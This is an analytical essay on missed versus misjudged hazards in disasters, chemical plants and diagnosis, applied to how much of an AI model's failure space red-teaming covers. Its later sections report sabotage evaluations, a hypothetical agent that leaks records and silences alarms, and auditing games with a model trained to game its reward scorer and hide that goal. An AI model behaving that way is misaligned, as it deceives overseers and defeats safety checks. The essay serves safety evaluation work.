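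The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had calculated how far a steady wind would push the deck sideways, and the bridge was strong enough for that. He had not considered that wind blowing past such a shallow, flexible deck could amplify a twisting motion until the deck broke apart. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers in the 1930s did not connect those failures with their own much heavier bridges. The design error was a generation failure, although the relevant history was available.

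The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had heaved up and down since before the bridge opened, and drivers called it Galloping Gertie. By the autumn of 1940, an engineer at the University of Washington was testing a model and proposing remedies. Officials kept the bridge open because they thought the movement was harmless. They misjudged a hazard everybody could see, so this counts as an evaluation failure, even though the real deck did not start to twist until the morning the bridge collapsed.

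### Warnings on file

Challenger is a much clearer case of a misjudged hazard. From 1982 NASA classed the joints in the Shuttle's boosters as parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and engineers found damaged seals after several flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo that the problem could kill people. The evening before the launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off the next morning at about 36°F.

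The engineers lost the argument partly because of how they presented their data. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious link between damage and temperature. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) included the flights without damage, nearly all of which had taken place in warm weather, and this made the link clear. The paper estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. NASA needed a better analysis of data it already had, and a longer hazard list would not have helped.

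The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 its owner, Tepco, estimated the highest credible tsunami at 5.7 metres, a figure it later raised slightly. Also in 2002, a government panel said that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. Tepco's engineers applied the panel's forecast to the plant in 2008 and calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast, asked a civil engineering society to study the question, and built no new defences in the meantime. In March 2011 waves of about 14 or 15 metres knocked out the plant's power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

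Tepco had considered this hazard in some detail, so its error was an evaluation failure. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, partly because it found the panel's forecast unreliable. The ruling is relevant to whether the executives were to blame, but not to which kind of error Tepco made.

Of the cases on this list, the Nimrod safety case most resembles what AI developers are now writing. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a compartment with no fire protection. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had listed fuel and the hot duct in that compartment as a hazard. The people who completed the case rated the risk as tolerable because they assumed leaks were unlikely,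 although the fleet had a long record of them. Many of those involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The military project team then closed the outstanding entries on a basis that Haddon-Cave found unrealistic. Listing a hazard without assessing it gives little more protection than leaving it out, but anyone who only counted the entries would have thought the list was sound.

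### New software in familiar machines

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. In two of the accidents, the operator had corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the program registered only part of the change and set up the beam wrongly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes the manufacturer's safety analysis, a fault tree that excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The tree included the entry "computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of four in a billion, but this apparently covered only faults in the computer's hardware.

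Nobody at the company had thought of the fast typist. But the older Therac-20 had a similar programming error and hurt nobody, because its physical interlocks stopped the beam whatever the computer did. If the excluded heading "programming errors" was specific enough to suggest an interlock, this is an evaluation failure. If it would only have suggested more software testing, the answer to question 3 is no, but the result is mixed because the company could still have corrected its overconfidence in tested software without imagining the fast typist.

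Boeing's 737 MAX had a program, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had listed unintended activation of MCAS as a hazard but judged it manageable because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore did not face the confusing alarms that the crews later faced.

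The entry on Boeing's list was specific enough to prompt a test, but it was the wrong test, and nobody seems to have considered the full combination of repeated activation and multiple alarms. Boeing could have discovered that its assumption about pilots was wrong without thinking of that combination, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. The certification decision therefore involved both a missed hazard and an evaluation failure. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the unmodified aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes fly while Boeing prepared a fix. That decision was an evaluation failure, since everyone knew about the hazard by then.

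### The fire that did not spread

Collections of disasters leave out hazards that people listed and judged correctly, because nothing happened. One of the few famous examples is from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, in a reaction that could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, using assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were still at least 1.6 times the energy released at every temperature. They added that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, so further work was "highly desirable".

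Physicists at Los Alamos were able to evaluate an alarming nuclear reaction once someone had raised the possibility. Eight years after that report, a reaction that nobody had raised, in the laboratory's own fuel, surprised physicists there.

Because several of the accidents involved more than one decision, they are easier to compare decision by decision.

| Decision | What people believed | Error |
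|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo: predicted yield | Lithium-7 is practically inert | Generation |
| Castle Bravo: danger zone and date | The margin is wide enough | Probably evaluation |
| Tacoma Narrows: design | Only steady wind pressure matters | Generation |
| Tacoma Narrows: staying open | The movement is harmless | Evaluation |
| Challenger: launch | The cold does not make the seals unsafe | Evaluation |
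| Fukushima: no new defences after 2008 | The forecast is too doubtful to act on | Evaluation |
| Nimrod: safety case | Fuel is unlikely to reach the duct | Evaluation |
| Therac-25: no interlocks | Testing has dealt with software errors | Mixed or evaluation |
| 737 MAX: certification | Pilots will respond within seconds | Mixed |
| 737 MAX: flying after the first crash | The risk is acceptable until the fix arrives | Evaluation |

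Evaluation failures outnumber generation failures in these cases, but the cases were chosen for being famous and well documented, so they are weak evidence of how common each error is. People remember accidents like Challenger partly because somebody wrote a memo and managers ignored it.

### Counts from chemical plants

The files of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates serious chemical accidents, are a less selective source. OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004) describes a CSB study of 167 incidents over 21 years involving dangerous chemical reactions, which killed 108 people. In more than 90% of the incidents, the information needed to prevent them was already documented and publicly available. Events unknown to everyone were therefore rare in this industry. But the figure doesn't show whether people at each plant had never come across the information or had read it and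 thought the danger was small.

Most American plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must carry out a process hazard analysis, usually a HAZOP, so investigators can sometimes check whether the analysis covered the accident. The closest thing to a direct count is Kaszniak's review of 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008, which caused 39 deaths and 282 injuries. According to MacGregor, the most common fault was that the hazard analysis had failed to identify credible causes. Several accidents involved more than one fault, though, so the most common fault may not have occurred in most of them.

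Paul Baybutt, a consultant on hazard analysis, separates the errors more carefully but does not count them. His paper *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (2003) lists reasons why an accident can happen despite an analysis, and most of them translate directly into the terms used here.

| What happened | Error |
|---|---|
| The team deliberately left the hazard out of the study | Evaluation |
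| The team did not know of the mechanism, or nobody anywhere did | Generation |
| The team overlooked it through tiredness, boredom or too much paperwork | Generation |
| The plant or the chain of events was too complicated for the team to work through | Usually generation |
| The team recorded one version of the accident and a different version happened | Depends on the grain |
| The team considered the accident and judged it not credible or not serious | Evaluation |
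| The team recommended a fix and managers wrongly decided that they could accept the risk | Evaluation |
| Managers agreed to the fix but had not finished it | Neither, unless it was a mistake to keep running meanwhile |

A team can also list a hazard but guard against only one of its causes. In Baybutt's example, the team worries that a vehicle might hit a pipe at ground level and recommends a barrier, but the pipe ruptures when somebody drops a heavy object on it from a lift. He also describes operators who have seen the temperature go a little too high several times without trouble. They may stop regarding it as dangerous, until it causes a runaway reaction. He adds that a team that has just found a serious new hazard may relax and move on to the next part of the plant, missing other hazards in the part it was studying.

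Thirteen years later, in *Process Safety Incidents*, Baybutt (2016) analysed a larger set of cases, consisting of 68 completed investigations by the Board and 12 other well-known accidents. Every hazard analysis the companies had done was deficient in some way. Some had not identified the incident, and some had relied on safeguards that were too general or consisted only of procedures. He does not say how many had each fault.

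Some of his other figures suggest that somebody often had some warning of the danger. Problems with safeguards appeared in 56% of the 68 investigations, and problems related to previous incidents in 32%. In 18%, people had got used to departures from safe practice because nothing bad had followed. These figures overlap heavily, however, since the average incident had five such problems and one had 13. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016), a summary from Baybutt's firm, adds that only about 40% of the incidents occurred in processes covered by the federal rules that require a hazard analysis. In many of the rest, there may have been no hazard list to check.

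Later reviews make hazard identification look much less important. In *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) studied 79 incidents. They listed the five most common factors in each of three overlapping groups of incidents. A factor scored one, two or three points for each list it appeared in, with the most points for the most severe group. Design and preventive maintenance each scored 6. Everyday awareness of hazards came seventh with 2, and formal hazard analysis was in none of the lists. But they also cite an earlier review of 60 of the Board's investigations that put both hazard analysis and hazard recognition among the top seven factors.

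*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 short summaries of incidents between 2020 and 2025 that the Board had not fully investigated. It assigns each incident one primary factor, the one that led to it most directly. Equipment integrity was the primary factor in 22 incidents, human and organisational factors in 19 and operating procedures in 11. Hazard analysis was never the primary factor, although it was sometimes a secondary one.

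I think the reviewers were answering different questions rather than disagreeing about what happened in the plants. If a pipe corrodes and bursts, Al-Douri and colleagues can record a failure of equipment integrity whether the engineers never thought about corrosion or expected the pipe to last another ten years. "Design", the top factor in the review by Wang and colleagues, also covers both errors, since a missing safety valve is a design fault whichever error caused it. A company can use these categories to see which department to fix, but they were never meant to separate missed hazards from misjudged ones.

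Specialists who have read many such reports tend to blame missing scenarios. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call scenario identification an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment and write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the original analysis. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call it the weakest link. Pasman and Rogers also co-wrote that paper, so the two sources are closer to one expert opinion than to two.

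Even a full investigation may not settle which error lay behind an accident. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after liquid naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the refinery's hazard analyses had identified overflows but its safeguards did not prevent this one, which sounds like an evaluation failure. According to AIHA (2024), a professional association for workplace health, the refinery had not considered what could happen if a particular vessel filled with liquid. That sounds like a generation failure, yet both descriptions come from the same investigation. "Overflow" was specific enough if it should have led an engineer to protect that vessel.

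An incident at the chemical company Cyanco is easier to classify. Before washing some equipment, workers considered the danger from hydrogen cyanide, decided that the risk was low and did not wear respirators. An operator then breathed in the gas. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company could not find the source of the gas or a plausible explanation for its release. This is still an evaluation failure, because a respirator would have protected the operator wherever the gas came from.

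### Wrong diagnoses

Doctors make the same two errors. They may never think of a patient's real illness, or they may think of it and wrongly rule it out. Medicine has far more cases than the chemical industry, and doctors can often explain afterwards what happened.

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors at five American hospitals, using records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. Errors in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and problems with the organisation to 65%. The most common single cause was "premature closure", in which the doctor stopped considering alternatives after finding a diagnosis that seemed to fit. Only 11 of the 320 recorded errors in thinking came from a lack of knowledge. So the doctors usually knew about the disease but either did not think of it or did not take it seriously for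 that patient. Premature closure includes both, and the study does not separate them.

The largest collection of this kind is in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (2009), in which Schiff and colleagues asked doctors to describe errors they had made or seen and analysed 583 reports.

| Where the main error occurred | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Ordering, carrying out or following up tests | 44% |
| Assessing the case | 32% |
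| Taking the patient's history | 10% |
| Physical examination | 10% |
| Referral or consultation | 3% |

The heading "Assessing the case" again combines both errors, failing to consider the right diagnosis and giving too much weight to a competing one. The test errors are also ambiguous, since a doctor who never ordered a scan may not have thought of the right disease, while one who lost the result may have suspected it.

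More recent studies are bigger or more systematic, but have the same limitation. Auerbach and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, had doctors review the records of 2,428 patients at 29 hospitals. They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of the patients. They estimated that eliminating problems in assessing patients would have prevented about 21% of the errors, and eliminating problems with tests about 20%.

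An experiment can avoid the need to reconstruct what doctors thought. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015), in *Early Diagnostic Suggestions Improve Accuracy of GPs*, gave 297 British family doctors nine difficult simulated patients. Doctors reached the right diagnosis 63% of the time without help, 69% when they saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking questions, and 64% when they saw the list only after reaching their own diagnosis.

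The early list removed about a sixth of the errors (6 of the 37 percentage points). Some doctors had evidently not thought of the right disease, but most errors remained even with the list. A doctor can skim a list without considering what is on it, so a sixth is probably a low estimate of the share due to generation failure. Giving doctors more hypotheses after they had settled on an answer hardly helped, which suggests that one kind of error can make the other harder to correct.

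### What distorts the counts

Investigators already know the outcome of the cases they study, and this can bias their judgement. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) showed that people who are told the outcome of an event think it was more predictable than people who are not told, and mostly do not notice the effect. Knowing the outcome also changes judgements about blame. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same cases with different outcomes. The share of "appropriate care" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the patient's injury was permanent instead of temporary.

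Hindsight tends to make generation failures look like evaluation failures, because vague entries such as "overflow" and "programming errors" look specific after an accident. Baybutt points out that the team may have had the crucial fact in its papers, but buried among hundreds of others. He correctly notes that one standard checklist alone ran to 46 pages. But he has a reason to stress how hard the job is, since he sells hazard analysis for a living and wrote the article with lawsuits against such teams in mind.

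Reviewers often disagree even when they have the same information. Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?*, asked doctors to identify biases in written accounts of diagnoses. The doctors found about twice as many when the account implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they disagreed about which biases were present. I expect similar disagreement about whether a team "considered" a hazard. How specifically the investigator describes the hazard can determine whether it counts as missed or misjudged before anyone looks at the evidence, and none of the reviews of chemical accidents or diagnoses has a rule for how specific to be.

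Records also make misjudged hazards easier to identify than missed ones. A team that writes down a hazard and misjudges it leaves evidence in the file, but if a hazard isn't in the file, the team may never have thought of it, or somebody may have dismissed it aloud. Hardeep Singh and colleagues found in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (2013) that doctors had written down no list of alternative diagnoses in about four fifths of 190 cases of error. Those doctors may have considered the right disease without recording it, or they may never have thought of it.

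Researchers will count too many generation failures if they treat a lack of records as proof that nobody thought of the hazard, and too few if they count only documented cases. Further investigation usually moves cases from missed to misjudged. Tepco described the 2011 tsunami as beyond its assumptions, and Fukushima could easily have passed for a generation failure until that August, when Tepco's earlier calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami became public. Organisations that fear lawsuits also have a reason not to write down the dangers they decided to accept.

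Finally, most missed hazards never cause an accident, so nobody learns that they were missed. MacGregor estimated how many there might be from one facilitator's hazard reviews, which listed 6,379 possible causes of accidents in a single year. MacGregor assumed that HAZOP misses 51% of such causes, that a tenth of the missed ones could release something dangerous, and that a tenth of those lack adequate safeguards. That gives about 32 serious gaps a year in one facilitator's reviews. Both of the tenths are guesses, and the 51% comes from comparisons that favoured MacGregor's own method. But even if the true number is 3, nearly all of these gaps must stay hidden, because plant explosions are rarer than that. Misjudged hazards can also stay harmless for years, but a later reviewer can find them by rereading the list.

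### How often each error happens

The counts show that neither error is rare, but they do not support a ratio of missed to misjudged hazards. Failure to identify hazards was the most common fault in Kaszniak's sample, and the experiment with family doctors shows that suggesting possible diagnoses can prevent errors. But most of those doctors' errors persisted even when they had a list of possible diagnoses, and several of the best-documented disasters happened after people had identified the danger in writing. The strongest figure is the one for chemical reactions. If more than 90% of those incidents could have been prevented with published information, then a hazard that nobody could have conceived of rarely explains an accident in a mature industry.

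Even a perfect count of past accidents might mislead people who build something new, because the share of accidents caused by each error depends on how complete the hazard list is. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards that need safeguards. The team lists 80 of them and misjudges one in ten of those, so it misses 20 hazards and misjudges 8. If each of these is equally likely to cause an accident, missed hazards will cause 71% of accidents. Now suppose that after decades of experience the team lists 95 hazards and still misjudges one in ten. It now misses 5 and misjudges 9 or 10, so missed hazards cause only about a third of accidents, even though the team's judgement hasn't changed.

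The seven accidents fit this pattern fairly well. Castle Bravo used a fuel that the United States had never tested in a full-scale bomb, and the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was exceptionally slender for its length. Both accidents involved generation failures. Challenger exploded on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight, the Fukushima plant had run for about 40 years, and the Nimrod had flown for more than 30. All three accidents involved evaluation failures. The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX combined familiar machines with new software, and fall in between. Seven hand-picked cases can't prove much, but they are consistent with NASA's experience that testing removes many unknown hazards early.

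Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives another reason to expect more missed hazards in new systems. She argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about what causes accidents that no longer cover every case, especially where computers are involved. She developed the main alternative to those tools, so she is hardly neutral, but the Therac-25's fault tree illustrates her point. It assigned precise probabilities to failures of the computer's hardware and left out the software that hurt people.

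New technology also makes hazards harder to judge. Tepco had centuries of tsunami records and Thiokol had data from two dozen flights, but the first users of a new kind of system may have no failure data. They will probably miss more hazards than engineers in an old industry and probably also estimate the ones they list less accurately. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the share of accidents due to missed hazards could be higher or lower than in an old industry.

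## How much of the space of failures red-teaming covers

The first users of a new kind of system have very little failure data, so AI developers try to produce some before release by red-teaming, with people or programs as the attackers. After a month of red-teaming, a company has a list of failures and probably fixes for most of them. Its board still has to decide about the failures red-teaming did not find.

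Coverage is the share of a model's failures, weighted by likelihood or severity, that red-teaming has found. Nobody can measure it directly, because the total includes failures that nobody has seen. Researchers estimate it from patterns in the failures already found, or they plant flaws in a model and count how many the red-teamers find.

### Targeted and open-ended searches

Targeted red-teaming tests for a hazard that is already on the list. *Gram* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested for sabotage by putting Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit it. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of these cases came from overeagerness, such as getting carried away with a role or pursuing a goal too hard.

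Open-ended red-teaming looks for hazards that are not on the hazard list. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and collects anything that looks worrying. Anthropic used the agent to assess Claude 4, and it found that some conversations tended to drift into "spiritual bliss", which a safety team is unlikely to have listed as a hazard.

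The company with the bug-fixing agent could run both a targeted and an open-ended search. For the targeted search, it would hide instructions in a hundred bug reports and count how often the agent leaks records, which would check the second row of its table. For the open-ended search, it would run the agent in a copy of its systems for a week and have somebody read the logs for anything odd. The hidden instructions could expose an evaluation failure but would probably not reveal the silenced alarms. Reading the logs might reveal them, if the reader realised that a silenced alarm mattered. Even an open-ended search depends on somebody choosing the scenarios and judging what counts as a problem.

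### What "we found nothing" is evidence for

When a red team finds nothing, the result is evidence about the failures it could have found, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find them. Kaur (2026) works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a developer uses a fixed set of 520 harmful requests, the size of the widely used public test AdvBench, to learn whether a model gives harmful answers at rate *p* or at half that rate. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ at the higher rate and (1 − *p*/2)⁵²⁰ at the lower one.

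| Higher harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | How strongly a clean result favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 14 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |

A clean result is good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. Testing more requests helps, but by Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 clean results cannot double the odds in favour of the lower of two possible rates of harm if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

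Skilled attackers can test a model's safety much more efficiently than a fixed set of requests can. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time, one failed attempt favours the conclusion that the model is safe by 9 to 1. A fixed set would need about 4,400 requests to provide equally strong evidence if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. But if the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur objects to judging red teams by how often their attacks succeed, because that figure omits how often they succeed against safe models.

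All these calculations apply to a listed harm and a fixed rule for recognising it. A judge who checks answers for advice on chemical weapons will mark a transcript as clean even if the agent silenced an alarm halfway through. The clean result, like the successful trial of the backups, is no evidence about the alarms.

### Estimating what a search would find next

While breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the probability of things they had not yet seen in intercepted messages (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). Good published it in 1953. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species, and it also works for failures.

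In a hypothetical test, the company draws 1,000 tasks at random from its real bug reports and has the agent attempt each one. Something goes wrong in 60 sessions, and the safety team sorts the failures into 11 kinds.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Breaks an unrelated feature | 22 |
| Marks a bug as fixed when it is not | 14 |
| Edits a file outside the project | 9 |
| Leaves debugging code behind | 5 |
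| Undoes a colleague's change | 3 |
| Writes a password into a log | 2 |
| Five other kinds | 1 each |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen. The result here is 5/60, or about 8%, so the search has covered about 92% of failures, weighted by how likely each kind is. The estimated chance that the next *session* will contain a new kind of failure is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

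To see why this works, take one of the 60 failures out of the record and ask whether it would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 59. It would have been new only if its kind appears once, which is true of 5 of the 60. The algebra is nearly as short. If failure *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of appearing in any session, the expected chance of something new after *n* sessions is the sum of

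*p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

over all the possible failures, since each must have stayed away *n* times and then appear. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *n* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives almost the same expression, with one factor of (1 − *p*ᵢ) missing, and for rare failures that factor is very close to 1.

The estimate is unusual in giving the safety team a figure for failures it cannot name, but the figure is rough. The team found only five one-off failures, and by chance could easily have found two or eight. The 0.5% could also consist of five unseen kinds that each appear once in 1,000 sessions, or of 500 kinds that each appear once in 100,000. It includes trivial failures along with deadly ones, so the team can't simply use it as *u*, the chance of a *serious* incident from anything unlisted.

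The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts failures into kinds. If someone groups the five kinds seen only once under "other unwanted actions", that heading has a count of 5, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests one sensible rule, which is to call a failure new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. This rule is close to the standard for deciding whether a hazard was on a list.

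### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers have used this mathematics for years in fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) often treats paths through the code as the species. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can set a threshold in advance and stop when the estimate reaches it.

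If a search has found no failures, a Good-Turing estimate based on failures would be zero, because no failure has been seen exactly once. Testers can instead count the paths that inputs take through the code. An input that exposes a new bug also takes a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about campaigns that have exposed no errors. A red team might similarly count new kinds of behaviour, most of them harmless, to estimate how much of the model's behaviour it has yet to see. But conversations have no equivalent of a code path that would settle whether two of them are the same.

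The estimate has also gone wrong in fuzzing. Many fuzzers are adaptive, meaning they try variations on any input that does something interesting. This breaks the estimate's assumption that inputs are sampled at random. According to a review of earlier research in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), existing methods significantly underestimated the risk from undiscovered bugs in this kind of fuzzing.

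Human red-teamers are even more adaptive. If the company's testers reproduce each of the five one-off failures to make sure it is real, every kind has appeared at least twice and the estimate drops to zero, although nobody has tested anything new. Reproducing failures is good practice, but the company has to leave those repeats out of the count. Testers who get bored with known failures and avoid them push the estimate too high, because nearly everything they report will be a one-off.

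A developer can also underestimate the chance of a new failure by checking the estimate after every session and stopping the first time it looks low enough, since it will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues solve this with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. If the developer sets a limit of 0.5% and a confidence of 95%, there is at most a 5% chance that testing will stop while the chance of a new failure in the next session is still 0.5% or more. The bound has to be calculated from the test results, because no number of tests fixed in advance could guarantee that the chance of a new failure is below the limit. There might always be so many rare failures that almost every one the developer finds is new.

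Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, where it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking. The basic version needs test tasks drawn from the same mix that the agent will face after release. An extension allows for a different mix if the developer knows how it differs. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary bug reports, but a developer can't randomly sample attacks that people will invent next year.

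### Comparing two teams

The estimated totals for the two British defence contractors come from capture-recapture, which needs two searches. The method multiplies the two teams' counts and divides the result by the number of items both teams found.

Say that the company hires two red teams, which work separately. One finds 24 kinds of failure and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The estimated total is

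24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 kinds of failure, so about 8 remain that neither has found, and coverage is 80%. This is a share of the kinds of failure and counts rare kinds as much as common ones, so it can differ greatly from a Good-Turing figure for the same model.

If the teams share ideas, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the second team talks to the first and then confirms four more of its findings. The second team now has 24 kinds, of which 16 are shared, and the estimated total falls to 24 × 24 / 16 = 36. The two teams still have the same 32 kinds between them, but the estimated number left to find has halved, from 8 to 4. Dividing up the work makes the estimate too high. If one team had concentrated on code and the other on emails, and they had only 4 findings in common, the estimate would have been 24 × 20 / 4 = 120.

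Teams that never meet can still think alike, perhaps because they took the same course or use the same language model to generate attacks. In the original example, there might be 40 kinds of failure that are fairly easy to find and another 60 that neither team would think of. If the first team finds 60% of the easy ones and the second finds 50%, the expected results are 24, 20 and an overlap of 12, as before. The calculation then gives 40, which is the number of failures that teams like these can find and doesn't include the other 60.

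### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Both methods work especially poorly for rare, severe failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of not appearing in the company's 1,000 trial sessions. If the agent then runs 20,000 sessions a year, the failure has an 86% chance of happening within the year. It adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in any one session, but if it would put the company out of business, it matters more than all 11 kinds in the table.

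*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to show up reliably in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous question a thousand times may still have a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for each question in a test set. They find that the highest chance grows as the set gets bigger, and that its logarithm roughly follows a power law in the number of questions.

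In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and under a power law it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to about 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would therefore get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although a tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

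Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method with questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. The method relies on only the ten highest chances in the test set, so an unrepresentative set can make the forecast inaccurate. It also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate that assumption.

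The researchers have to name a behaviour before they can measure how likely it is. The company could have used forecasts of this kind to learn that its figure for leaked records was too low, but the forecasts would not have revealed that the alarms were missing from its table.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

Software testers can also estimate what they have missed by planting small bugs in a program, running their tests, and counting the planted bugs that go undetected. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this gives the best available estimate of the defects left after testing, if the planted bugs resemble real ones.

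Researchers have begun to run auditing games, in which one group trains an AI model to have a flaw and another group has to work out what is wrong with it. Because the flaw is known, the researchers can check whether the investigators missed it. If they did, a record of the investigation can show whether they never thought of the right explanation or thought of it but failed to confirm it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later researchers have therefore mostly used AI investigators, which can start afresh as often as necessary.

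| Investigators | What they knew about the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks's human teams | Not what it was | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Anthropic's investigator agent, same game | Not what it was | 13% of runs |
| The same agent, many runs pooled | Not what it was | 42% |
| Anthropic's open-ended red-teaming agent | Not what it was | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Anthropic's test-writing agent | Exactly what it was | 88% of runs |

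The last agent had the easier task of building a test for a behaviour described to it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but agents did much better at testing for a flaw they had been told about than at discovering one themselves.

Anthropic found that its investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis, much as doctors do in premature closure. Pooling many runs helped, but perhaps less than it should have. If four independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The whole pool did about as well as those four runs would if someone picked out the right answer. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the agent sometimes lost the right answer when combining them. The open-ended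 red-teaming agent produced many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

### Failing to think of it and failing to confirm it

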